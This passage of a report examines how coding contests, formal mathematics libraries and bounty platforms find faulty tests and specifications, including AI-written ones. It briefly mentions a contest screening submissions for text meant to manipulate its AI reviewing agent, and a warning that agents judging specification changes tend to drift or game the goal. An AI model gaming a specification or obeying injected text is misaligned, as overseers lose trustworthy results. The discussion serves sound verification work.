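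That discussion was about how to organise the library and whether people could formalize a solution within a few hours, and nobody asked who would check the problem statements. Joseph Myers pointed out that much of the work in easy problems is understanding exactly what the informal text means, so a formal statement would already be most of the way to a solution. Alex Meiburg suggested designing problems specially for Lean, for example with an unfamiliar type that turns out to behave like the natural numbers. Such problems would leave solvers something to discover, but readers would have no familiar version to compare the statement with.

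### How often wrong programs pass

Most contest sites don't release their tests, so researchers who want to train or compare AI models on contest problems have to write their own. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) showed how unreliable the early collections were. DeepMind's researchers chose 50 problems from each collection that their model had apparently solved and checked one passing program per problem by hand. In APPS, a widely used collection, 60 percent of these programs were wrong. In the raw version of DeepMind's own collection, CodeContests, 62 percent were wrong. After the researchers generated more tests and dropped problems that still had too few, the CodeContests figure fell to 4 percent, or two programs out of 50. It was 46 percent if programs that were too slow also count as failures.

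The extra tests caused the opposite problem by rejecting correct programs. The team had made them by altering existing inputs, without a validator for each problem. When Wang and colleagues wrote validators with the help of an AI model, only 67.1 percent of the 1.18 million generated tests were legal. They also ran 1.72 million real submissions on 10,166 of the problems. On more than 4,000 of these, the tests rejected at least 90 percent of the correct programs, either because inputs were illegal or because the collection had no checkers for problems with several right answers.

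In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how many known wrong programs pass the tests in four collections. They used 2,000 problems, half of which needed a special checker. An AI agent then looked for inputs that would break the programs that had passed.

| Tests | Wrong programs that pass, ordinary problems | Wrong programs that pass, problems with a special checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
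| CodeContests | 24% | 22% |
| HardTests | 21% | 25% |
| TACO | 16% | 15% |
| CodeContests+ | 14% | 16% |
| CodeContests+ with the agent's hacks | 4% | 4% |

These percentages are not comparable with AlphaCode's, because Shi and colleagues measured the share of known wrong programs that passed, while the AlphaCode team measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. The 4 percent in the last row may be too low for new programs, since the agent designed its inputs to break particular programs that the earlier tests had missed. When Shi and colleagues improved the validators in one step, the tests caught slightly fewer wrong programs. Some wrong programs had previously failed only because of illegal inputs.

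The expected outputs can also be wrong. When no trusted solution is available, some researchers use the majority answer from several AI-written programs. In *X-Coder* (2026), the majority answer of eight programs was wrong for 5.27 percent of test outputs. *AetherCode* (2025) reports tests that accept every correct program its developers collected and reject every incorrect one. This is a sensible standard for a problem package too, although it only covers mistakes that appear in the collected programs.

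There is less evidence about the sites' own tests. *Codehacks* (2025) cites a study of 541,552 programs that AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, had accepted. Additional random tests found at least one faulty program for 43.1 percent of the 939 problems, though the share of programs that were faulty could be much smaller. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,046 programs from the Universal Online Judge that had passed the standard tests before a user hacked them. It also describes two cases in which the official tests of USACO, the United States' computing olympiad, accepted a faulty program. So even experienced problem setters leave gaps in their tests, but nobody seems to have measured what share of accepted programs on a major site is wrong.

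AI models have become good at finding such faults. The best model that Deng and colleagues tested broke 77 percent of the 1,046 programs, using only the description and the code. They also trained a much smaller model to search for failing inputs, which raised its success rate across their two benchmarks from 41 to 63 percent.

### What carries over to formal specifications

A platform for verified challenges can adopt validators almost unchanged. Someone other than the author writes an ordinary program that checks whether the description allows a given input, and the platform compares the program's results with the precondition on random inputs. If they disagree on x = 0, as could have happened in Round 891, either the program or the precondition is wrong.

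A proof platform can test a postcondition as carefully as contest sites should test a checker. In *AutoCode* (2025), an AI model first writes 40 cases, each with an input, a plausible output, the correct output and the correct verdict. It then writes three candidate checkers, and the system keeps the one that judges the most cases correctly. A proof platform could use the same kind of cases to test an author's draft against the criteria for a good specification.

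The platform can supplement mutation testing with solutions that must fail. For the sorting challenge, one such solution could be a program that drops duplicates, which small automatic changes are unlikely to produce. If the postcondition accepts the program's output on every test input, the specification is probably too weak. The platform should run these programs again after every edit, since the fault in Round 1048 came from a late change to a problem the team had already tested.

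Open hacking can continue after publication, with the specification as the target. A hacker would submit an input and output that the specification accepts but the description rules out, or the reverse. Lean can confirm whether the specification accepts the pair, but a person has to judge whether the description allows it. Corrections also take more work than on Codeforces. An uphack adds one test and doesn't change old results, but when a specification changes, earlier proofs don't count for the new version. The platform has to keep both versions and ask solvers to prove their programs again. It also has to decide how to reward hackers and authors, in both reputation and money.

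Hidden tests do not carry over, because a solver can read the specification and write a program to fit any gap in it. Suppose the author of the sorting challenge checks the order with a helper function that counts down its steps, a common way to make sure that a function ends:

```lean
def orderedFor : Nat → List Int → Bool
  | 0, _ => true
  | k + 1, x :: y :: ys => decide (x ≤ y) && orderedFor k (y :: ys)
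  | _, _ => true

theorem sortInts_ordered (xs : List Int) :
    orderedFor 1000 (sortInts xs) = true := sorry
```

The helper compares neighbours 1,000 times and then returns `true`, regardless of the remaining elements. Even with the permutation theorem, a solver can therefore sort only the first 1,001 elements and prove that the program meets the specification. If the longest list in the author's tests has 1,000 elements, the specification gives the right verdict on every test. On an ordinary judge, omitting longer lists would do little harm, because contestants would not know about the gap and would have no reason to stop sorting after 1,001 elements. A proof platform needs a check that covers every length. Here, an attempt to prove that each input has only one acceptable output would fail and reveal the gap.

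## How formal mathematics libraries review contributed statements

Formal mathematics libraries depend on people to find errors in contributed statements, both those who read a statement before it enters the library and later contributors who try to build on it. Contest sites find most errors in a problem by running programs on tests, but libraries can seldom do this because a typical statement covers infinitely many objects and no program can evaluate it.

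### Why reviewers concentrate on definitions

Reviewers have to judge the statement and the definitions behind it. They may also ask for a shorter or faster proof, but they don't have to check whether a proof is correct, because the kernel does that.

The following faulty definition comes from Formal Conjectures, a collection of mathematical problems in Lean that Google DeepMind started. Firsching and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, give it as an example of an error that contributors have since fixed:

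```lean
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The author wanted to define polynomials with only odd coefficients, such as 1 + 3x. But in Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are all 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfies the definition. Any theorem that assumes a polynomial satisfies it is therefore vacuously true, and the kernel will accept a proof however absurd the conclusion. The corrected definition only requires the coefficients up to the polynomial's degree to be odd.

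A reviewer could easily miss this error, but the next person to use the definition probably won't. Anyone who tries to prove that 1 + 3x qualifies will get stuck at x², whose coefficient is 0. The developers of Tau Ceti, a new Lean library, argue that trust in mathematics generally comes from this kind of use, not really from initial review. In their view, mathematicians come to trust a result after others have proved more theorems on top of its definitions and connected it to other areas.

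This protection depends on how many people use a definition. The sorting challenge relies on Lean's `Perm`, which appears in many other proofs, so an error in it would probably have surfaced by now. A definition used in only one theorem gets no such test, and recent mathematics needs many new definitions. In Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, a team of postdoctoral researchers wrote Lean statements, without proofs, for 50 theorems that the *Annals of Mathematics* published in the 2020s. To do so, they had to write many new definitions, which they got accepted into Mathlib.

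### Mathlib and the Archive of Formal Proofs

Mathlib has more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, according to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Anyone can propose an addition or comment on one, but a maintainer has to approve it. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, lists the main criteria as generality, integration with the rest of the library, maintainability and style. Someone who defines sorted lists of integers, for example, should expect to be asked for a definition that covers any ordered type. More people can then use the definition, so someone is more likely to notice an error in it.

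Contributors may use AI if they disclose it, understand what they submit and can justify it. The rule leaves a person answerable for every definition, but it doesn't reduce the work for reviewers. Ilin blames strict human review for Mathlib's growth remaining linear while AI systems produce more and more proofs.

According to the Formal Conjectures team, anyone who adds a new definition through Mathlib must wait for it to pass review and appear in a monthly release, and then for the team to move its own repository to that release. Reviewers may also want a more general version than the conjecture requires. The team therefore keeps 251 files of definitions and lemmas in its own repository and offers them to Mathlib later.

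The Archive of Formal Proofs, which collects work in Isabelle, is more like a journal. Its editors review each submission, and accepted entries remain separate works, although the archive keeps them working with new versions of Isabelle. Two entries can define the same concept differently, so a definition may get little use outside its own entry. Quanta Magazine's *Building the Mathematical Library of the Future* reports that Coq users similarly formalized a lot of mathematics, but in a decentralized and unorganized way.

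### Formal Conjectures

A proof at least shows that a statement isn't false. Open problems have no proof, so Formal Conjectures has to find errors without one, like a coding platform that publishes challenges without a reference solution. It contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems and 2,923 are problems that mathematicians have solved, though often without a formal proof. The other 2,994 support these. About 45 percent of all statements come from a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems.

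People who have experience with Lean and know the subject review every contribution. Several Mathlib maintainers and other experts also audited the setup and the initial problems before the first release in May 2025. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most submissions now involve AI tools. Reviewers also use language models to compare a statement with its source, and they run AlphaProof, DeepMind's AI prover, on submissions before accepting them.

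The team asks anyone who introduces a definition to prove simple facts about it. The repository has 2,144 of these test statements and 608 statements that develop the basic theory of a definition. Together they make up 36.4 percent of the collection, and about 98 percent of them have proofs in the repository.

A test lemma about the integers would have exposed another of the corrected errors, which was in the definition of polynomial growth for groups. The growth function of a group counts the elements that one can reach by combining at most n generators. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, this count is at most C·nᵈ for every n ≥ 1. The Lean definition also required the bound to hold at n = 0. The count there is 1, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. If d is 0, the bound is the constant C, which only finite groups satisfy. The definition therefore excluded the integers,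 a standard example of polynomial growth, whose count is 2n + 1.

Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as the smallest number with a certain property. Contributors declare the answer separately and fix its type, because otherwise the answer's type can change what the statement means. For example, if a statement reads `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry` and the solver replaces the placeholder with the natural number 0, Lean interprets the whole line as arithmetic on natural numbers, where 1 / 2 is 0, and the equation is true. It is also true if the solver uses the fraction 1. A coding challenge avoids this ambiguity if its function signature fixes the output type, as `sortInts` does.

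### Where the errors come from

Firsching and colleagues sort misformalizations into three levels. At the *translation* level, the source is accurate and explicit, and the person writing the Lean version made the mistake. An *underspecified* source is accurate but leaves out details that experts take for granted. At the *source* level, the published text doesn't say what its author intended. The repository's contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations:

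| Level | Type | Fixed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced bracket applies a limit to an equation instead of a number |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | The definition of odd coefficients includes the zeros above the degree |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | The Lean version omits a condition that the source states |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | The source means "for all large enough N", but the Lean version covers every N |
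| Source | Reporting | 15 | A later paper drops the words "at most" from a condition |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | The published problem lacks an upper bound and is trivial as written |

Translation-level errors account for 87 percent of the fixes. Their share of all errors may be lower, because a Lean expert can correct a translation without knowing the subject, but recognising an error in the source takes a specialist. Some attempts to formalize a problem have improved the source. After several attempts at Erdős Problem 978, which asks whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values of a certain kind, the website added conditions missing from the original question.

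The 291 fixes don't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many errors remain. A better estimate comes from an audit of 100 statements drawn at random from those not marked as open. The team found 14 that did not match their source:

- Seven differed in minor ways and were at least as hard to prove as the intended statement.
- Four were impossible to prove.
- Three were weaker than the intended claim, and at most two of those had a trivial proof.

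These errors matter little when comparing AI provers. The four impossible statements limit the best score to 96 percent, and the weak ones can add at most three points to a score. But the team calls 14 percent a lower bound on the error rate, and the sample included 43 test or basic-theory statements, nearly all of which already had proofs. If all 14 errors were among the other 57 statements, the rate there would be about 25 percent. So even with expert reviewers, test lemmas and AI provers, the error rate is no lower than the one in ten expected when careful people write program specifications. This may be partly because research mathematics is harder to state than most programming problems.

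### Attempts to prove and disprove each statement

The team regularly runs AI provers on the whole repository to look for proofs and disproofs, then inspects the results, most of which reveal misformalizations. An unexpectedly short proof suggests that a statement is too weak, and a short disproof suggests that it lacks a condition.

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran their own AI prover on 236 targets that the repository listed as open. It settled eight and also found several misformalizations by producing short disproofs. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture, which says that certain spaces are spheres, and its Lean statement was missing a hypothesis.

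An author can easily omit the *Hausdorff condition* from such a statement. This condition says that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Most textbooks include it in the definition of a manifold, a space that looks like ordinary space close up, but in Mathlib an author has to add it separately. The three-dimensional version of the conjecture says that a compact, connected manifold without a boundary is a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. If one point of a three-dimensional sphere is doubled, so that the two copies share all their neighbours, every loop can still shrink to a point, but the space is no longer a sphere. Without the Hausdorff condition, this space counts as a manifold, so the formal statement is false even though the conjecture has been proved.

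An extra hypothesis, by contrast, makes a statement easier to prove. The repository's version of Erdős Problem 124, a question in number theory, contained a hypothesis that didn't belong there. Boris Alexeev gave this version to the AI prover Aristotle, which proved it. If the proof had needed the extra hypothesis, Aristotle would have solved only a special case. But the proof never used that hypothesis, so it also proved the intended statement.

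A coding platform could look for unnecessary preconditions in the same way, by deleting each one from an accepted solution and checking whether the proof still works. Suppose the sorting challenge required sorted output only for non-empty lists. Most solvers would prove their solutions correct without using that assumption, and the platform could then suggest that the author remove it. The method is less useful when solvers rely on the precondition, because the description may allow it.

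AI attempts are more informative for famous conjectures than for coding challenges, where a trivial solution may be legitimate. If an AI model needs only ten lines to prove a conjecture that has been open for 50 years, reviewers know that something is probably wrong.

A correct formal statement can still be wrongly labelled as an open problem. Hatfield's benchmark of unsolved conjectures credited Gemini 3 Flash with solving a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list in 178 seconds. Paul Lezeau pointed out that the model had proved a trivial upper bound, which was already in the literature but which the repository had marked as open, although the comment above the statement mentioned a reference. Of 100 statements the team had randomly selected from those marked as open, three later turned out to have been settled already. A platform could similarly pay a bounty for a routine exercise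 if its author presents it as an unsolved problem.

### Frozen versions

Every correction changes what a benchmark measures, so the team publishes numbered snapshots that it never alters. A correction to a statement in version 1 appears only in version 2. Each snapshot also pins the versions of Lean and Mathlib, because a library update can change what a statement means even when its text stays the same.

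Leaving old snapshots unedited means that anyone who uses one also gets its known errors, but it still seems a good rule for coding challenges. A solver who has worked on a proof for a week needs to know that the specification won't change before they submit it. The platform can list known faults beside an old version without editing it.

### What a statement written in advance is worth

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that the company had formulated its results fully in Lean. The copy of the project in the archive that Ilin describes has 641,073 lines of Lean, including related results on another set of equations. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so readers can skip nearly all of these lines, but they still need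 to read the statement of the final theorem.

OpenAI adapted that statement from Formal Conjectures, which already contained a Lean version of the official prize problem. The problem lists four alternatives, A to D, and OpenAI proved C and D, in which the flow breaks down while an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Firsching and colleagues, OpenAI changed only the imports, labels, namespace and notation. A reader can compare the two versions line by line, which takes far less work than judging a new formalization of the problem.

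People who had no part in the proof wrote the statement and made it public before OpenAI announced its result, so they had no reason to choose a formulation that would suit that result. Other mathematicians and AI provers also had a chance to find errors in the statement before the announcement. This removes the suspicion that the people claiming the result made the problem easier, but it doesn't prove that the statement is correct, and the audit shows that some errors go unnoticed. Formal proofs of two other major results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, also used statements that were already in the repository.

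The specification for a coding challenge has to come from someone who doesn't gain if a particular solution wins. Publishing it before any solution is not enough, because the author may have already planned a trivial solution, as in the fraudulent route challenge.

### Collections open to AI-written work

Three newer Lean collections accept statements that AI systems have written, and each uses a different method to check them.

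Lean Pool is an archive of finished projects, which AI agents help collect and maintain. When Ilin analysed it in September 2026, it had 211 projects, 102 written by AI and 39 by people and AI together. Lean Pool's *lean-pool* now gives the total as 406. Each project needs a card that names its authors and sources and pairs every main result with an informal description. The rules also forbid unfinished proofs and extra axioms.

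Automatic checks can enforce most of these rules but can't determine whether a description matches its theorem, so the archive used a language model for that. Ilin found 69 pairs of reports on the same contribution, and the verdicts matched in only 37. Some of the disagreement may be justified, because contributors had revised their code or the archive had switched models between reviews. No pair covered an identical version, so the figures don't measure how consistent the reviewer was, and nobody checked independently whether its verdicts were right.

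The six recorded reports from a redesigned reviewer, which read large projects in sections, had a median price equivalent of $89, compared with $0.20 for the earlier reports. The archive had switched the service off by the time of Ilin's analysis. Ilin says AI wrote almost all of the paper, though its figures come from the archive's records.

Maintenance can also change a statement after it has passed review. When Lean Pool moved to Lean 4.34.0, 97 of the 191 projects it tested no longer compiled, and AI agents repaired them. Some repairs strengthened the hypotheses of supporting results, so those results now apply to fewer cases. Ilin notes that a successful build doesn't show that every statement kept its meaning. A coding platform that lets an AI agent update old challenges should therefore compare each specification before and after the update, and treat any changed specification as a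 new version.

Tau Ceti is a single library, like Mathlib, but AI systems write all of its code. People write and review the roadmaps, which set out the mathematics to add. AI reviewers then follow published instructions, also written by people, to check for misformalizations, vacuous statements, and contributions that only move a difficulty somewhere else. The developers don't claim that this process is sufficient. They call AI-written definitions untrustworthy at first, and hope that enough later theorems will expose the bad ones. They are also testing ways to measure the quality of the reviews, using human and AI judges to compare them.

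Palomar is a registry of verified results whose code stays in the authors' repositories. Terence Tao, who helps run it, explained the need for it in *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new. He wrote that people who aren't experts in Lean find it hard to tell whether a repository proves the claimed result, partly because someone has to compare the formal statement with the informal one.

The Palomar registry requires a separate file that contains only the statements and the definitions they need. The file can have at most 1,000 lines, and its definitions need explanatory comments. It may import only Lean's core library, Mathlib, Tau Ceti and CSLib, a Lean library for computer science. If it imports Tau Ceti or CSLib, the registry displays a prominent notice, because readers then have more to trust. The proof can use any other code, and Comparator checks that it establishes the published statements.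 These rules would stop an author from hiding a faulty definition in a private helper library, though the author could still put one in the statements file.

| Collection | What a contributor must supply | Who compares the statement with its meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean Pool | An informal description of each main result | A language model, when the service is running |
| Tau Ceti | Work that follows a roadmap reviewed by people | AI reviewers, then later users |
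| Palomar | A short statement file with restricted imports, and details of the sources | An automated review, then the reader |

None of the three requires someone other than the contributor to approve every statement. Palomar's template includes a warning that a successful check doesn't establish that a result is significant, new or faithful to its source.

### What a platform for coding challenges lacks

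Programming has fewer shared definitions than mathematics. The sorting challenge can take `Pairwise` and `Perm` from Lean's library, but an author who asks for a delivery route or a safe file path may have to define those terms first. Restricting imports, as Palomar does, helps only if the permitted libraries contain what authors need. A platform could build its own collection of common definitions and test them with lemmas, as Formal Conjectures does. The author of the upload challenge could then use a definition of "inside this folder" already tested on `uploads/../settings`.

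Challenges also get little reuse. Once someone has solved one, nobody has to prove anything else from its specification, so a fault can go unnoticed. The platform can create some use artificially by asking the author, or an AI prover, to derive facts that ought to follow. For the sorting challenge, one such fact is that the total stays the same:

```lean
example (xs ys : List Int) (h : IsSortOf xs ys) :
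    ys.sum = xs.sum := sorry
```

The correct definition of `IsSortOf` makes it easy to prove that a sorted list has the same sum as the original, because reordering a list doesn't change its sum. The proof is impossible if `IsSortOf` requires only an ordered list with the same members. That version accepts `[1, 2]` as a sorted form of `[2, 2, 1]`, and the sums are 3 and 5. Trying to prove such facts can therefore expose a specification that is too weak, but not one that is unsatisfiable, because an unsatisfiable specification implies every such fact.

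Expert reviewers are the hardest part to replace. Someone who reviews an Erdős problem can compare the Lean version with a published text, and many mathematicians care whether a famous conjecture is stated correctly. For a new coding challenge, the same person usually writes both the description and the specification. The reviewer may need to know about file systems or tax rules as well as Lean, and few people with that knowledge will check a stranger's challenge for its own sake, so a platform will probably have to reward them.

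## Reputation, deposits and bounties for specification authors

To get specifications checked and discourage dishonest authors, a platform can give more rights to authors whose earlier challenges held up, make authors risk money on their specifications, and pay people who find faults.

### Reputation and cheap accounts

Reputation scores usually unlock rights in steps, as they do on Codewars. A platform for verified challenges could quarantine every new author's work, let authors publish directly once ten of their challenges have gone three months without a confirmed fault, and let them review other people's work after thirty such challenges. Reviewers could then concentrate on newcomers, and established authors would have rights to lose.

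A reputation system only works if points are hard to fake. An attacker with two accounts can post an easy challenge from one and solve it from the other, and both accounts gain points. With 50 accounts, the attacker can also supply votes and favourable reviews, and losing one account hardly matters.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), analysed this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers do work for one another. Such networks often give the same job to several computers to limit the harm from one bad computer, but this fails if one computer poses as several. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, this attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that everyone has roughly equal resources. If that were true, the network could give all accounts a demanding puzzle at the same moment, and a person with one computer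 could solve it for only one account. On a challenge platform, someone who can afford to run 50 AI agents would pass such a test for 50 accounts.

A website has a central authority, its operator. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, researchers cite certification by a trusted authority more often than any other solution. The authority must make sure that each person gets exactly one identity, which in practice takes manual or in-person checks, and it must revoke lost and stolen identities. Certification is expensive and would shut out pseudonymous contributors such as the Arena's founder. It also doesn't stop an attacker from paying people to lend their names.

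Another response is to give more weight to praise from trusted users. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, starts from a few users whom the operator trusts in advance. Every user divides one unit of trust among the people they have had good experiences with. If c_ij is the share that user i gives to user j, and p_j is user j's share of the operator's initial trust, the scores t satisfy

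t_j = (1 − a) · Σ_i c_ij t_i + a · p_j

where a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the initial trust. The scores add up to 1. An account has a score of 0 if no chain of praise leads to it from the operator's trusted users, so 50 fake accounts that praise only each other get nothing.

The fake accounts do gain score if an honest user praises one of them. Suppose a is 0.2, and a user with a score of 0.01 gives a tenth of their trust to one fake account. The fake accounts then reach a combined score of 0.004, however many there are. Trust given to the group keeps circulating inside it, so this is five times what a single account would get from the same praise if it passed its trust on to honest users. But the group can't raise its score further without more praise from outside.

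A patient attacker can earn that praise by doing good work. XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, long had a single volunteer maintainer. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes, while other accounts, possibly run by the same people, pressed the maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer who could publish releases. A February 2024 release contained a backdoor that could let its creator run commands on some computers through their remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it a month later because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. EigenTrust would probably have ranked Jia Tan highly, since real users had reason to value the earlier work.

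A platform should compare the cost of earning a rank with what an author could gain by abusing it. If reviewing rights require thirty sound challenges, and each costs $20 in AI computing, an attacker can buy those rights for $600 and some waiting. The platform can use reputation to decide whose work reviewers read first, but it shouldn't exempt anyone from automatic tests, and a challenge with a large bounty needs an independent review whatever its author's rank.

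### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit puts a price on each attempt, even from a new account. Suppose a dishonest author gains G if a bad specification goes unnoticed, and loses a deposit D and gains nothing if someone detects it. If the probability of detection is p, the author's average profit is

(1 − p)G − pD

An author acting in bad faith loses money on average when the deposit D is greater than G(1 − p)/p, where G is the gain if the bad faith goes undetected and p is the probability of detection. For a gain of $100, the deposit has to exceed 100 × 0.2/0.8 = $25 if p is 0.8, and 100 × 0.9/0.1 = $900 if p is 0.1.

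Honest authors also lose deposits, because at least one in ten of their specifications is faulty. If an author makes errors at a rate e, and the platform detects honest errors as often as planted ones, the average loss per challenge is epD. At the minimum deposit this equals eG(1 − p):

| Chance of detection | Minimum deposit | Average loss with 10% errors | Average loss with 50% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
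| 0.8 | $25 | $2 | $10 |
| 0.5 | $100 | $5 | $25 |
| 0.1 | $900 | $9 | $45 |

Losing $900 on one challenge in a hundred can be hard to bear, even though the average loss is only $9 per challenge. The author also has to tie up $900 for every open challenge, which many volunteers can't afford.

The table also understates what large deposits cost honest authors, whose errors are easier to detect because they aren't hidden. If the platform detects 80 percent of honest errors but only 10 percent of planted ones, it still needs a deposit of $900 to deter deceivers. An honest author with a 10 percent error rate then loses 0.1 × 0.8 × 900 = $72 per challenge on average, and few people would post under those terms.

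Improving detection or reducing the possible gain is usually better than requiring a larger deposit. Raising the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the minimum deposit from $900 to $100. Detection counts only if it happens before the platform returns the deposit, so deposits held for a week do little about weak specifications that take months to notice.

Deposits work better against bounty fraud than against sabotage. A platform knows how much bounty money an author could take, but not how much a flaw in widely used upload code is worth to an attacker. If the flaw is worth $1 million, deterring the attacker requires a deposit of $250,000 even when the probability of detection is 0.8.

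### Stakes and challenges

The platform can give the forfeited deposit to whoever exposes the fault. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (Carré, Gabriel and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in SPRIG, a system for mathematical proofs too long to write out in full. A claimer publishes the main steps of a proof and puts down a stake. A skeptic who doubts a step pays a bounty to question it, and the claimer must then supply more detail within a time limit. Whoever answers the question gets the skeptic's bounty, but if nobody does, the skeptic gets a stake from the claimer. After a fixed number of rounds, only a proof that a computer can check counts as an answer.

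Most disputes should end earlier, because whoever expects to lose can save money by giving up. Carré and colleagues compare this with chess masters, who resign before checkmate.

Carré and colleagues also analysed a simplified game with one claimer and one skeptic, in which half of all proofs are valid. If a challenge costs too much relative to what the skeptic can win, the skeptic never challenges, and half of the accepted proofs are wrong. With a large enough stake, the skeptic challenges every proof and nearly all accepted proofs are valid, but claimers publish only when they are confident. If they need to be at least 50 percent sure, a quarter of the valid proofs are never published. Carré and colleagues therefore favour the smallest stake that still makes the skeptic challenge every time. A challenge platform faces the same trade-off, because deposits must be large enough to give people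 a reason to look for faults, but large deposits keep authors away.

One of their variants would help honest authors. The stake starts low and rises over time, so an obvious slip, such as a mistake in notation, costs little. A platform could set the deposit at $25 for the first month and $900 after that. If people find honest errors in the first month, the average loss in the example above falls from $72 to $2. The platform would have to hold back any bounty until the higher deposit applied, and stop authors from withdrawing early. Authors would still need the $900, either at the start or when the deposit rises.

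The SPRIG paper lists several ways to abuse the protocol. A skeptic can question every step at once to exhaust the claimer. A claimer can surround the weak step with harmless ones that look difficult, or question their own proof from a second account and delay the answers, so that others think someone is already checking it. A dishonest challenge author could similarly report their own fault from a second account and collect the deposit. If the finder gets half of each forfeited deposit, an author who always reports first loses only the other half, so the deposit has to be twice as large to deter them.

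Every statement in SPRIG is already formal, so a computer can settle any dispute over a proof if it lasts long enough. This does not extend to disputes about whether a specification matches its description, which a computer cannot decide however much detail is added.

### Bounties on Proofgold

Proofgold is a cryptocurrency network on which users publish formal definitions, conjectures and proofs, and attach bounties to conjectures. Unlike Proof Market, it pays the bounty to whoever proves the conjecture or its negation, so people can earn money by showing that a conjecture is false as written. A coding platform could likewise pay the bounty to a solver who proves that no program meets the specification.

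In 2020, the network automatically placed a bounty on a computer-generated statement in each of its first 5,000 blocks, the batches in which it records transactions. Brown, Kaliszyk and colleagues (2022) report in *Proofgold* that users had settled 38 percent of these statements by May 2022. Some were much easier than they looked. Brown and colleagues collected one bounty for a long formula full of technical conditions that ended in x₁ = x₁, which is always true. The main difficulty was working out which parts of the formula mattered.

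One class of bounties depended on a faulty definition of *loops*, which are algebraic structures with an identity element. Combining the identity element with any other element leaves that other element unchanged. The definition did not require the identity element to belong to the structure. Each problem was a claim that no loop with certain properties exists, and the omission made all these claims easy to disprove.

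A Proofgold developer used the error to collect the bounties and then chose to place them on corrected versions. Under the rules described by Brown and colleagues, a stranger could have kept the money, since every proof was valid.

After the first 5,000 blocks, the network stopped generating statements at random. For the next 10,000 blocks, half of each block's reward went into a fund for larger bounties on meaningful statements, which people chose through a community forum. Choosing statements by hand also makes it harder to farm rewards. Carré and colleagues describe how users could farm rewards in Mathcoin, a proposed market for bets on unproved statements. A user could post a trivial statement, bet on it at the starting price of 0.5, prove it at once and collect 1. A challenge platform that adds its own money to every bounty would be open to the same trick.

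### Spec Hunt

In Spec Hunt, the companion to Paradigm's compiler contest, entrants look for programs on which solidity-lean, a formal model of Ethereum's main programming language, behaves differently from the real system. They have found many errors in the model, even though Spec Hunt pays nothing.

According to Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge*, an entrant submits one file that contains the program and specifies which function to call with which inputs. The contest's software makes the call on both systems and compares whether it succeeded, what it returned, which events it recorded and what it left in storage. The entrant can state an expected difference, but only the measured difference counts.

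An automatic check rejects unsupported features, and another screens the file for text meant to manipulate the AI agent that reviews it. The agent then looks for the cause, corrects the model and merges the correction, and the entrant gets one point. In July 2026, Robinson showed in *d204 push-after-dangling-write deep-clears (WS2 residue)* that the model erased old data when a program added an empty element to a list, while the real system only increased the list's length. The review took less than an hour.

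Two findings count as duplicates if one correction removes both. Because the agent corrects the model before it looks at the next submission, a disguised copy of an old finding no longer produces a difference and earns nothing. In *solidity-lean divergence*, Robinson submitted a case that an earlier correction had already covered, ten days after the finding about lists, and the agent rejected it within 14 minutes. Only the first person to report an error gets the point, so a second account doesn't help.

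On 23 October 2026, the leaderboard in Paradigm's *Break the Formal Semantics* credited the top ten entrants with 252 distinct findings from 944 attempts. The top four made 188 of those findings. The totals combine programs that the specification wrongly rejected with programs for which it gave a wrong answer. Paradigm had expected gaps in the specification, which AI systems had written, but the count still shows how many errors a few motivated people can find in one that already compiles and runs.

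Spec Hunt avoids most disputes about intent because the real system defines the right answer. A platform can use the same approach when a challenge asks for a verified version of existing software, such as a file parser, but not when the description is the only record of what the author wanted besides the specification itself.

The contest also relies on an AI agent to correct the specification, with people available for difficult cases. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* warns that letting agents judge which specification changes are acceptable tends to cause drift or lead agents to game the goal. Spec Hunt limits that risk by requiring every correction to reproduce behaviour the software has measured.

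### Certora's contests

Certora, a company that verifies blockchain programs, pays outsiders to write specifications and scores them by planting bugs. Entrants write *rules* that describe how existing code should behave. Zoid explains in *Practical Guide to Certora Formal Verification Contests* that the judges first run each entrant's rules on the original code, where they must all pass. The judges then replace the code with altered copies, one at a time. An entrant catches a planted bug if at least one of their rules fails on the altered copy.

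In Zoid's example, the original function transfers a token to a chosen recipient, and the altered version sends it to the program itself. The rule "after a transfer, the recipient owns the token" holds for the original and fails for the altered version.

Certora publishes some planted bugs at the start of a contest so that entrants can practise, and keeps the others secret until the end. It has shifted prize money towards the secret ones. In Code4rena's *Certora-GMX Formal Verification* (2023), 35 percent of the $40,000 prize pool was for secret planted bugs and 55 percent was for serious real bugs. In Certora's (2025) rules for a $20,000 contest on Blend, a lending system, those shares were 70 and 20 percent. The remaining 10 percent in both contests was for catching the published bugs.

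The first two contests for programs written in Rust had these results, according to Certora (2025), in *Inside Certora's First Soroban Contests*:

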